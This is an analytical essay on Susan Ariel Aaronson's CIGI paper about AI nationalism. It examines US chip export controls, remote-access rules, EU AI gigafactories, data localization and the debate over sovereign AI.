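# Susan Ariel Aaronson's "The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects"

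## The paper and its definition of AI nationalism

*The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* is a policy paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson, a scholar of international trade. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada, published it in September 2024 as CIGI Papers No. 306. The paper covers what governments do to build up artificial intelligence at home and how those efforts affect AI developers abroad. Aaronson argues that a government that holds back other countries' AI to help its own may weaken innovation at home and lose the trust of countries it needs.

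Aaronson is a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University and a senior fellow at CIGI. She directs the university's Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, which maps how countries govern data. Her earlier work includes a 2001 book on public campaigns over globalization and a 2019 article on digital protectionism. The US National Science Foundation, through an institute for trustworthy AI, funded part of the research for the paper, which ranks the United States among the most active AI nationalist nations.

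Aaronson asks what nations are doing to nurture AI within their borders, whether some of those actions distort trade, and what effects the distortions have. For the first two questions, she relies mainly on government documents and process tracing, which follows the chain of cause and effect within a single case. For the third, she draws largely on existing research in economics and governance and makes no new estimate of lost trade or innovation. A revised version, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025), published in the Journal of World Trade, adds a fourth question, whether some nations have adopted beggar-thy-neighbour policies, which benefit one country at the expense of others.

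### Some terms from trade policy

A developer building an AI system needs data, expertise, algorithms, capital and what Aaronson calls AI infrastructure, meaning networked high-speed computers and the advanced chips that power them. These inputs make up the AI supply chain. Most countries have to get some of them from abroad, which gives other governments leverage. Officials in one country may be able to slow down developers in another by cutting off chips or data.

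Protectionists believe a government should ensure that domestic producers dominate the domestic market. Their tools include tariffs, quotas, subsidies and performance requirements (conditions on how a firm does business, such as buying local parts). Countries sign trade agreements partly to limit each other's use of these tools. A central principle of these agreements, non-discrimination, requires a country to treat foreign suppliers alike and, where it has committed to do so, no worse than its own. The agreements also allow exceptions to protect public health, privacy or national security. A policy can therefore distort trade, by shifting market conditions between domestic and foreign producers, without having a protectionist purpose or breaking the law.

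As Aaronson concedes, nobody has a settled test for when that happens, and the official reports she cites support this. The Office of the US Trade Representative, which publishes an annual survey of foreign trade barriers, raised AI regulation as a possible barrier in 2023. Canada and the European Union, both significant AI exporters, had reported no barriers to AI by December of that year.

### "Nationalism" or "sovereignty"

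The paper depends on a distinction between policies that advance AI at home and policies that hamper the production of or trade in foreign AI. Aaronson reserves the term "AI nationalism" for policies that hamper foreign AI, "with or without direct intent". The definition covers a ban on selling chips to another country's labs but not a grant to a domestic university lab.

Other writers already called government efforts of this sort "sovereignty". Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, defined AI sovereignty in *Exploring the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) of Brazil* (2023) as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Belli feared that a country running only foreign systems would become a digital colony, but explicitly did not advocate autarchy, the attempt to do without foreign trade. In SiliconANGLE's *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024), Pablo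 Chavez, a former Google Cloud vice president, described sovereign AI as governments developing and deploying AI strategically to protect national security, competitiveness and well-being. Chavez thought much of this could be positive if allies avoided putting up digital walls against each other, but warned that it could also further fragment the global digital ecosystem.

Aaronson quotes both definitions but prefers the term "AI nationalism", which she takes from the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), Hogarth predicted that machine learning would unsettle economies and armies so badly that states would enter an arms race, back national champions and block foreign takeovers. Since then, Aaronson writes, a growing number of countries have taken a "neo-mercantilist" approach and are willing to impede foreign competitors or benefit domestic ones. Her 2025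 article gives a shorter reason for using the term, which is that these policies are "oriented towards the nation".

That reason is too broad, because a national scholarship scheme is as oriented towards the nation as an export ban, and if orientation is the test, her distinction between promoting and hampering disappears. Hogarth uses the term just as broadly. The essay lists nine actions that states take to advance their interests in AI, from research funding, which Aaronson's definition leaves out, to the nationalisation of AI companies. Hogarth did not oppose all of them. Borrowing George Orwell's contrast between defensive patriotism and power-seeking nationalism, Hogarth thought "a kind of AI Patriotism" would probably be good for smaller countries in the short term, and wondered whether Britain should buy the AI lab DeepMind back from Google. The AI Now Institute uses "AI nationalism"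 differently, chiefly for the rhetoric of an AI arms race.

Still, she has a case against "sovereignty". The word names a goal but not what a government does to foreigners in pursuit of it, and its meaning has loosened since she wrote. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, complains that people now invoke it for measures that have little to do with autonomy, such as "sovereign" clouds that depend on foreign providers. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* points out that companies use it too, to mean control over their own data and models. Neither use shows whether a country's market is open to foreign developers, which is what a trade scholar wants to know.

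### Intent and effect

Aaronson's definition includes the phrase "with or without direct intent," so it depends on effects. But a footnote on national AI strategies seems to bring in purpose, because she writes there that a government acts "in a nationalist and often protectionist manner" when it uses sovereign AI policies to weaken or disadvantage foreign competitors.

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is nationalist if judged by its effect but not if judged by the footnote. It lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the EU has found adequate, and only 15 had qualified when Aaronson was writing. A developer anywhere else faces extra procedures before it can train a model on Europeans' personal data, so the law hampers foreign AI. But as Aaronson herself says, such rules exist to protect privacy, not to distort trade.

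Strictly, the two statements are compatible, since the footnote could describe one way of being nationalist among several. It also makes sense to look at effects because motives are hard to prove and governments rarely admit to hostile ones. US officials maintain that their chip controls have nothing to do with containing China's economic growth, while Chinese officials see them as discriminatory and a threat to that growth. A firm that has lost its supplier is in the same position whichever account is true.

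But an effects test is very broad. Almost any rule about data puts someone abroad at a disadvantage, and Aaronson's summary even lists Chile's and Canada's incentives for skilled immigrants alongside bans on chip sales to China. Her moral conclusions need the narrower reading. She asks how countries can claim to be trustworthy "if they consistently favour local competitors". That is a fair question for a government that set out to favour them, but it has much less force against one that wrote a privacy law and created some paperwork for foreigners.

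### Where she thinks it began

Aaronson's history starts in China, where the government issued Made in China 2025 in 2015. This was a ten-year plan to overtake the world's technological leaders in ten sectors, including "advanced information technology". In 2017 the government followed it with a plan specifically for AI, to build capacity at home and encourage Chinese technology companies to expand abroad. It carried out the AI plan through subsidies, research money, venture funds and forced technology transfer, in which foreign firms must hand over know-how.

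Officials in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Britain came to see this as a national security problem. Data thefts, including the hack of the US Office of Personnel Management, added to the alarm in North America. Aaronson says AI nationalism took hold in the United States after China's announcement and gradually spread to many American allies and trading partners.

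Europe had a separate and older motive. After the 2008 financial crisis, EU officials began to care less about exporting to the world and more about "strategic autonomy", meaning that the EU should not depend on any other country or group of countries. They now call it "open strategic autonomy".

Aaronson's account has AI nationalism taking hold in Washington, which is odd given her definition. Forced technology transfer clearly hampers foreign firms, and China was using it before the United States restricted chips. Hogarth, writing in 2018, put China "way out ahead of everyone else" in national AI strategy. He called protectionism a winning strategy for China and credited it with making China the only country besides the United States with top-tier AI companies. Aaronson herself reports that analysts describe China's efforts as a great success. This makes China an awkward opening case for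 a paper about how such policies backfire, and she does not really deal with the problem.

### The eight policies

Aaronson lists her cases in a table headed "Examples of AI Nationalism with Potential Trade-Distorting Effects". The summary below draws on that table and her discussion of each policy.

| Policy | Who uses it | Does she see an aim to impede foreigners? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy laws | China, EU, Russia and others | No; the purpose is privacy |
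| Local storage rules for data | El Salvador, Russia, Vietnam | None identified; governments cite security, privacy or jobs |
| Rules on personal and "important" data | China | None identified, but vague terms act as a barrier |
| Limits on data sales | United States | The ban singles out China, Iran and Russia, on security grounds |
| Data sharing | EU | No; the aim is to help domestic firms |
| Data provenance rules (disclosure of where training data came from) | EU | No, though most high-risk systems are American or Chinese |
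| Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | United States, Japan, some EU countries | Yes, against China |
| Subsidies for AI infrastructure | China, EU, United States | No; the aim is to help domestic firms |

Only the chip controls clearly fit the footnote's definition. The American limits on data sales are a doubtful case because they name their targets but cite espionage and blackmail as the concern and don't mention AI competition. The footnote's definition therefore covers one or two instances of AI nationalism here, but there are as many as eight if we judge by effects, as the heading of Aaronson's table suggests she does.

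The subsidy row illustrates the reasoning. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced that European AI start-ups would get access to Europe's supercomputers to train their models. The EU is also funding "AI factories", computing centres where firms and public bodies can develop and test large models. These opportunities are open only to European entities. If a start-up in Toronto and one in Tallinn have the same idea, the Estonian firm can train its model on a publicly funded machine, while the Canadian firm has to find computing time elsewhere. The policy distorts trade in the sense that it changes market conditions between the two firms.

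It is less clear whether this *hampers* the Canadian firm, which can still buy everything it could before and is worse off only relative to a rival. A Chinese lab under chip controls, by contrast, can no longer legally buy a product that was once for sale. The definition uses "hamper" for both situations. Aaronson seems to recognize the difficulty, because she says that computing subsidies "may be trade distorting if foreign market actors are excluded" but that nobody designed them to distort trade.

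Governments also choose whether to exclude foreigners. The United States has a comparable scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which began a pilot in January 2024. It serves only researchers in the country, but foreigners working at American institutions will apparently be able to take part. Japan has gone further and declared its "data spaces", shared pools of data, open to foreign companies. These cases support Aaronson's distinction better than her definition does, since they show governments promoting AI at home while leaving at least some room for outsiders.

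Aaronson acknowledges that her cases are "selective, descriptive and incomplete" and do not give a full account of any one country. She examines only the data and infrastructure parts of the supply chain, leaving out source code, algorithms and intellectual property, and promises a broader analysis in later work. Her eight chosen examples can show that such policies exist and how they might do harm, but not how common they are or, without a comparison group, whether countries that use them fare worse than those that don't. The examples are limited support for the title's claim of an "age" of AI nationalism, and Aaronson writes in her 2025 article that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies.

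## Whether chip export controls slow a rival or rebound on the sender

Chip export controls are the only policy on Aaronson's list that governments clearly adopted to hold back another country's AI, so they are the best test of her claim that such policies backfire. The dispute is over how much the controls slow Chinese developers, how much they cost those developers' former suppliers, and whether the delay is worth that cost.

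### How the controls work

The United States began its chip export controls on 7 October 2022 with a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. According to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule covered advanced computing chips, the equipment for making them, and supplies for supercomputers and chip factories. Exporters needed a licence to ship a listed chip to China, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal.

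A ban on American exports alone would have done little, because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips. The United States therefore also applies its export rules to foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or production equipment. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a Taiwanese factory that relies on controlled American machines, the factory needs a licence from Washington to deliver the order, even though neither firm is American and the chip never enters the United States. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same principle to more chipmaking equipment and also put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

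The United States needed the Netherlands to cooperate on export controls because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government tightened its restrictions on chipmaking machines in September 2023, citing the need to limit China's ability to make chips for AI. Japan, Britain and Canada also introduced controls. According to Aaronson's 2025 account, many allies joined voluntarily, but American officials "warned and even bullied others".

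The US limited investment separately. In August 2023 President Joe Biden ordered officials to draw up rules that would require Americans to report some investments in foreign AI and other critical technologies, and ban others. The Treasury, which completed the rules in October 2024, was concerned that investors provide management help and introductions to talented people as well as money. Congress has since written the limits into law. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would carry out that law, and public comments are due by 7 December 2026.

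### Looser, then tighter

Aaronson complained in 2024 that the United States kept changing its rules, which confused foreign firms and raised their costs. It has changed them substantially since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

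In December 2025 President Donald Trump allowed the American company Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications to export the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States, and Chinese buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised its tariffs on chips of the same performance at about the same time.

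Remote use was the larger gap. A Chinese developer can train a model by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, and a rule about shipping hardware to Chinese firms doesn't clearly cover that arrangement. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was, but this left the rental gap open.

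The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, directly addresses the renting of chips. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "a significant volume of computing power" to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of a chip's speed. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 would reach the limit, far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a new model. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

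The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions.

### Aaronson's case against the controls

Aaronson calls export controls "the policy equivalent of the game whack-a-mole". When a government blocks one route, buyers find another, and the underlying problem remains. She wrote that two years before the rule on rented chips, and events since have fit her description rather well.

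Chinese firms may be able to get around the controls, but doing so can be expensive. Aaronson herself reports that Chinese city governments began offering start-ups vouchers for computing time because the controls had pushed up its price. That is evidence that the controls were having some effect.

Aaronson next argues that export controls hurt the country that imposes them. Western firms that rely on the Chinese market lose sales, and China may retaliate. Her example is Document 79, a 2022 directive from the Chinese agency that supervises state-owned companies. It requires state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace their foreign software by 2027 and to report their progress every quarter. If they comply, American software firms will lose customers in a dispute that began over hardware.

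Aaronson's 2025 article describes the directive as retaliation, which is hard to establish. The directive dates from the same year as the first chip rule, and China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology since at least 2015. Another common example has the same problem. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists a $47.5 billion Chinese semiconductor fund announced in May 2024. It was the third such fund in a decade, and China had set up the first two before the 2022 controls. The controls probably made Chinese officials more determined to pursue a goal they already had.

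Aaronson also argues that export restrictions can leave a country's own market to a few giant firms, which then get lazy. This is in tension with the whack-a-mole comparison, which implies that the controls fail. If they do fail, Chinese competitors still put pressure on American firms, so the controls harm competition at home only to the extent that they work.

Aaronson says that no one knows whether controls will slow authoritarian uses of AI. They may not, because recognizing faces in camera footage takes far less computing power than training a leading language model, and a police force can do it with chips the controls have never covered.

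### The security case

Supporters of the controls believe computing power is the input China finds hardest to replace. In its November 2026 rule, the bureau argues that anyone with enough computing power can build and run AI models that help armed forces and spy agencies. The uses it lists include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (In the rule, the bureau calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.)

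On this view, a leak is a reason to enforce the rules better. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to ensure that nobody can circumvent existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Many in Congress want to go further. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Representative Michael Lawler told colleagues cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The House has passed Lawler's bill to extend the controls to remote access.

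The case for chip export controls holds even if they only delay China. If a new model can find weaknesses in other people's software, a country that has it a year early can spend that year repairing its own software. The whack-a-mole objection is therefore weaker against a policy that only aims to buy time.

A stronger objection is that delaying China now could make it harder to delay later. When Chinese firms can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have more reason to buy inferior domestic ones, which gives Chinese chipmakers the revenue and experience they need to improve. If those chipmakers catch up, the United States will lose this leverage. The bureau's argument about military uses therefore doesn't establish the value of a delay, which depends on how the United States uses the extra time and how much the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry.

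### Evidence from patents and sales

To support her claim that both sides lose, Aaronson (2025) cites a World Bank working paper, which she summarizes as finding that US export controls reduced innovation in both the United States and China. But that paper, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), examines the Entity List, an American list of foreign organizations that need licences to receive certain goods and technology. Its data on the list end in 2021, before the chip rules began.

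They identified 182 firms that the United States had put on the list, out of about 28,000 Chinese firms that filed patents regularly. They then compared the patents of listed and unlisted firms before and after the listings, giving more weight to unlisted firms whose initial characteristics and patent portfolios were similar to those of the listed firms. The two groups appeared to move in parallel before the listings, so a later divergence is probably due to the sanctions.

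The listed firms later produced fewer patents, and other inventors cited them less. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing collaborators caused much of it. Firms that already had many patents, or worked in fields where China was close to the American level, suffered less. If the same holds for AI, the controls may do the least harm to the strongest Chinese developers, who worry U.S. officials most.

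Chinese firms that were not on the list also patented slightly less if they worked in the same fields or built on technology from the sanctioned fields. But Chinese firms in fields that supplied the sanctioned ones patented slightly more. This lends some support to the worry that sanctions encourage China to develop its own substitutes.

Cao and colleagues found no comparable general effect in the United States. Patenting fell among US firms that had Chinese collaborators, but Aaronson's summary presents this as a finding about the whole country. The Cao study is good evidence that blacklisting hurts the blacklisted firms. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of denying a product to an entire country, and patents are at best a rough guide to who can build a better AI model.

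The costs to American suppliers show up more clearly in their sales and finances. CSIS knew of only one prominent study that had measured them, an April 2024 report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The report matched export controls to records of which firms supplied which customers. It found that American suppliers stopped selling to the targeted Chinese customers, as intended, but struggled to replace them at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' market value dropped sizably, and their profitability, employment and bank lending to them also fell.

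Aaronson is right, then, that export controls hurt the sender, but it is less clear that they make the sender less innovative. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at research spending, patent filings and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017, and found no substantial evidence of harm. Demand for AI chips soared during those years, which could have hidden a loss. Still, a firm can lose a large customer and keep spending heavily on research, particularly if other customers want its product.

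### What a narrowing gap can show

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, Sebastian Raschka reported that month in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The strongest American models were some months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but a gap that small does not prove that the controls failed.

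The effect of chip export controls is the difference between China's current lag in AI and the lag it would have had without them, which nobody can observe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers were two years behind in 2022 and are six months behind now. If they would have caught up without the controls, the controls set them back six months. If they would have been six months behind anyway, the controls achieved nothing. And if the shortage of chips forced them to find more efficient methods, they might even have been further behind without the controls.

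Cao and colleagues could estimate an effect like this because the United States blacklisted some Chinese firms and left similar ones alone. The chip rules apply to all of China, so there is no untouched group of Chinese developers to compare with. The leaks make the effect even harder to estimate. A Chinese model trained on rented American chips is poor evidence that China can manage without them, and it doesn't show what a well-enforced control would do.

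A comparison of the best models also leaves out how much computing power each country has to run them. Developers need chips to run a model for their users as well as to train it. Two countries might have equally good models while only one has enough computing power to use its model in millions of offices or in its armed forces. That would count as a success for the controls, even though model rankings wouldn't show it.

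### "Beggar thy neighbour"

Aaronson's 2025 article adds the harsher charge that the United States, by denying China chips, data and capital together, has adopted what might be called a beggar-thy-neighbour policy. She quotes the economist Joan Robinson, who in 1937 defined such policies as "designed to benefit one nation at the expense of the rest". Aaronson can't think of another case in which one country withheld so many of the inputs to a product. The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc is an obvious candidate.

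Robinson was writing about governments that tried to protect jobs in the Depression by manipulating exchange rates and tariffs. A devaluation raises a country's exports and employment but lowers its neighbours'. A country that bans chip exports gives up sales instead, at least at first. If the aim is to keep a rival's army from getting better weapons, the ban doesn't fit Robinson's definition very well. It does fit the looser modern definition that Aaronson also gives, in which a policy benefits country A at the expense of country B, but an arms embargo fits that definition too.

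This charge is also in some tension with her main argument, because a policy that rebounds on the sender doesn't benefit the sender. Aaronson could answer that Robinson wrote "designed", and that a government can try to gain at others' expense and fail.

Aaronson's strongest evidence of bad faith is that the United States doesn't deny the same inputs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are also authoritarian. Whether this is inconsistent depends on the purpose of the controls, and American officials have cited both national security and human rights. Because the Gulf states are generally aligned with Washington, supplying them is compatible with a policy against arming a rival, but much harder to reconcile with one against helping repressive governments.

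The recent rules suggest both security and commercial motives. The November 2026 rule on data centres exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because the bureau doesn't consider them the same kind of threat. A government that simply wanted to hold back Chinese business would have had no reason to exempt them. The H200 decision seems harder to justify on security grounds, because a 25% share of the price doesn't make a chip any less dangerous in Chinese hands. The administration can reply that it still bans sales of the most advanced chips, but the payment and the condition that American customers' supplies must not suffer both look like commercial terms.

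The licensing rule for the five extra countries comes closest to what Aaronson has in mind. A Malaysian company that wants advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia now needs an American licence. An American company building a data centre there doesn't, provided the exporter reports the sale. The security argument for this is that the US government can supervise an American firm more easily. But the rule also gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones in five countries that are not the target of the controls.

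## Whether subsidies, data localization and sovereign AI help the countries that adopt them

Most of the governments Aaronson describes are trying to build up AI at home rather than hold back a rival. She thinks these efforts can also backfire, though less directly, by weakening competition and widening the gap between rich and poor countries.

### What governments spend

Aaronson writes that academics developed most AI models for the field's first 60 years, but that many universities can no longer afford the computers. Most of the subsidies in her survey therefore pay for computing time. These include the EU's AI factories and the computing vouchers that 17 Chinese city governments, including Shanghai's, pledged in early 2024 for use in state-run data centres. America's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource offers academics data, software and training as well as computing. Officials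 planned to judge its pilot partly by how many underserved researchers used it.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found that public funding for AI research in eight countries rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. In March 2024 Saudi Arabia announced plans to invest about $40 billion from its sovereign wealth fund in AI at home and abroad. Aaronson lists these figures together and concludes that most countries can't keep up, although a wealth fund invests to get its money back, unlike a research council.

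Private companies now spend far more than any of these governments. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and their peers will probably put over $700 billion into data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

The EU hopes to narrow the gap with "AI gigafactories", computing centres several times the size of its AI factories, and on 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. The advertised cost is €30 billion. McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that about €10 billion ($11.4 billion) of that would be public money. Even if all of it arrives, the public money will be less than 2% of what the big technology companies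 are spending this year.

Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm so far. The EU expects member states to match that, and the rest depends on a future budget that governments haven't agreed yet. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, said in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that it would choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to open within 18 months. But some governments needed more time to find their share. The deadline for one of the two groups of bids has moved to 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), so a decision on those bids in early 2027 looks optimistic.

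The chips for Europe's AI gigafactories will still come from America, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The project has some value even so, because the US government could refuse to sell Europe more chips, but taking back chips already running in Finland or Spain would be much harder than cutting off a rented cloud service.

### Rules that keep data at home

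The EU and India control exports of personal data in opposite ways. The EU adds a country to its list of adequate destinations only after several EU agencies and the member states have approved it. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets data go anywhere except to countries the government names, and India had not published its list when Aaronson wrote. A small country that neither the EU nor India has considered can therefore receive Indian data freely but needs extra paperwork for European data.

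Russia requires companies to store and process certain data about its citizens inside Russia. China has required security assessments for some data transfers abroad since September 2022, and in 2023 it announced restrictions on "important" data without clearly defining the term. In March 2024, Chinese regulators exempted trade and transport data that contained no personal or important data, but this did little to help foreign firms, which still didn't know what data counted as important.

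The United States has no general privacy law, but President Biden ordered limits on data sales in February 2024, and the Trump administration put them into effect in April 2025 as the Data Security Program. Aaronson and Moreno, in *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, describe the program as a form of export control. It bars foreign adversaries, and anyone under their direction, from accessing government-related data and bulk genetic, location, health, financial and other sensitive data.

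Aaronson argues that data localization, which some governments hope will encourage local AI, can instead favour the largest foreign cloud companies because the cost of complying is largely fixed. To use invented numbers, if a provider must spend $10 million on servers in a country, that comes to $10 per customer for a company with a million customers there and $1,000 per customer for one with 10,000. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can absorb the expense, but a smaller provider may leave.

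This argument is stronger for small foreign providers than for local ones. A cloud company whose servers are already all in the country has nothing to move, and the rule may rid it of some competitors. Localization could therefore help a country that has such companies, but in a country without them, customers are likely to have fewer providers and higher bills.

Aaronson would rather limit what people do with data than where they keep it. Under the purpose limits she favours, a company can sell data only for purposes it defined when it collected the data. She reasons that tight border controls on data won't stop a hostile government, which can buy data from brokers, scrape it from the web or steal it. A purpose limit won't stop theft either, but it would leave brokers with less to sell, and it treats domestic and foreign buyers alike, which a trade scholar would prefer. The two approaches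 can be combined, though, as in the EU's privacy law, which contains both a purpose limit and transfer rules.

### From less competition to "haves and have nots"

Aaronson worries that holding back foreign rivals leaves the home market to a few giant firms. She argues that these firms get lazy and charge more, which hurts the poor most. Developing countries need AI to keep their exports competitive, so they pay rents (prices above what a competitive market would allow) to firms in the countries that subsidize AI most heavily. This further divides the world into AI "haves and have nots".

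This reasoning applies better to a ban on foreign products than to a computing subsidy. Cheap time on a supercomputer can let a start-up enter a market it couldn't otherwise afford to enter. If a gigafactory lets one more European lab compete with OpenAI and Google, customers everywhere have more choice.

Research on competition and innovation is largely inconclusive, as Aaronson concedes. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) found that competition from Chinese imports increased innovation in exposed European industries. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found the opposite among American firms. Both results are plausible, because competition gives a firm a reason to innovate but reduces the profit that pays for research. It is also unclear how far either result applies to AI, where a foreign competitor may have better technology as well as lower prices.

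The AI industry could have become concentrated without nationalism, even under completely free trade. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission counted only about 20 firms with the infrastructure, computing power, capital and data to develop and deploy tools for making large language models. Aaronson herself attributes the concentration to economies of scale and scope, through which success brings a firm the resources for more success.

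Aaronson's discussion of competition policy offers a more convincing mechanism. A government that sees its biggest AI companies as national champions has a reason not to enforce competition rules against them, even if it never excludes a foreign competitor. In 2020 the Chinese government warned 27 large internet companies that they were breaking competition rules, then fined some of them and blocked several big mergers and share offerings. By 2022 growth had slowed, and President Xi Jinping promised to support internet platforms in creating jobs and competing internationally. In the United States, officials worried that reining in their own technology giants would help China's. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and in China the slowdown alone might explain the change in policy.

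The claim about rents is harder to accept, because monopoly raises prices but subsidies usually lower them. Foreign customers share the benefit, and the producing country's taxpayers pay for it. A hospital in Nairobi that uses a cheap model from a subsidized lab in Shanghai is receiving some of China's subsidy. A Kenyan developer who wants to sell a competing model is more likely to lose out. Poorer countries may get to use AI at a reasonable price without ever learning to make it. But many of them lacked the necessary skills and infrastructure before anyone adopted an AI strategy, so ending the subsidies wouldn't close the gap.

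### The comparison with steel

Aaronson (2024), in *AI could become the 'new steel' as overcapacity risk goes unnoticed*, raises a different worry, that AI could end up with overcapacity as steel did. In the 19th century, governments decided that steel was essential to growth and national security, so they supported local producers and kept foreign ones out. By the 1950s the world had too much steel and manufacturers were replacing it with plastics and aluminium, but Japan, India, the United States and Europe kept their capacity.

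If AI is overproduced, as steel was, prices will fall, which would weaken the monopoly argument. Lower prices would help buyers in poor countries but hurt whoever paid for the production capacity. The predictions of glut and monopoly could still both come true if ordinary computing became cheap while a few firms kept the best models to themselves.

Fears of a glut have grown since 2024, but private companies are doing most of the building, so nationalism would be at most a small part of the cause. AI chips also age much faster than steel mills. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that most chips lose value as more advanced versions come out. A decades-long glut like steel's therefore seems unlikely, but a government that wants AI capacity for security reasons will have to keep replacing it. The public contribution to the gigafactories is a guarantee to buy computing time. If the price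 of computing falls before the sites open, taxpayers could pay above the market rate, depending on the contracts.

### The case for building at home

The case for sovereign AI became much stronger in June 2026, when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two powerful models from the American company Anthropic. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), over 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first, and worldwide access to Fable returned after about two weeks. Foreign businesses that relied on Fable had to wait until then.

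Abroad, the ban mostly prompted fears of an American "kill switch", according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a workshop held that month. Similar concerns had already appeared in an Australian report and a Dutch one, which Aaronson cites as signs that AI nationalism could alienate smaller economies. The Australian advisers mentioned American and European industrial policy, but they also warned that a few mostly American companies controlled generative AI. The Dutch government feared "strategic dependencies" on US firms, and it could reasonably conclude from this that the Netherlands needs its own computers.

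Few advocates of sovereign AI want a country to make everything itself. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, accepts that some dependence on the US and China is unavoidable. It recommends four strategies: specializing in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with one of the superpowers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries. None of these requires a government to hamper foreign developers, so a country could follow this advice without practising AI nationalism in Aaronson's sense.

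Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. They think almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals to finished applications, and that attempts may leave expensive facilities idle. They propose "managed interdependence", in which a government would map what it depends on at each layer, fix what it realistically can, buy from several suppliers and insist on technical standards that make switching easy. Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both think tanks, which say that donations didn't influence the findings. These companies would gain if governments decided not to build their own systems, but they would gain less from customers who can easily switch.

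Rafal Rohozinski, a senior fellow at CIGI like Aaronson, sees more need than she does for countries to build their own AI. In *Sovereignty by Download*, he writes that allies that don't will be "tenants" whose landlord may raise the rent or end the lease. He lists national efforts in Switzerland, France, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and declares that "none of this is protectionism". That conclusion is too quick, because whether a programme is protectionist depends on its terms for foreigners, which he doesn't examine.

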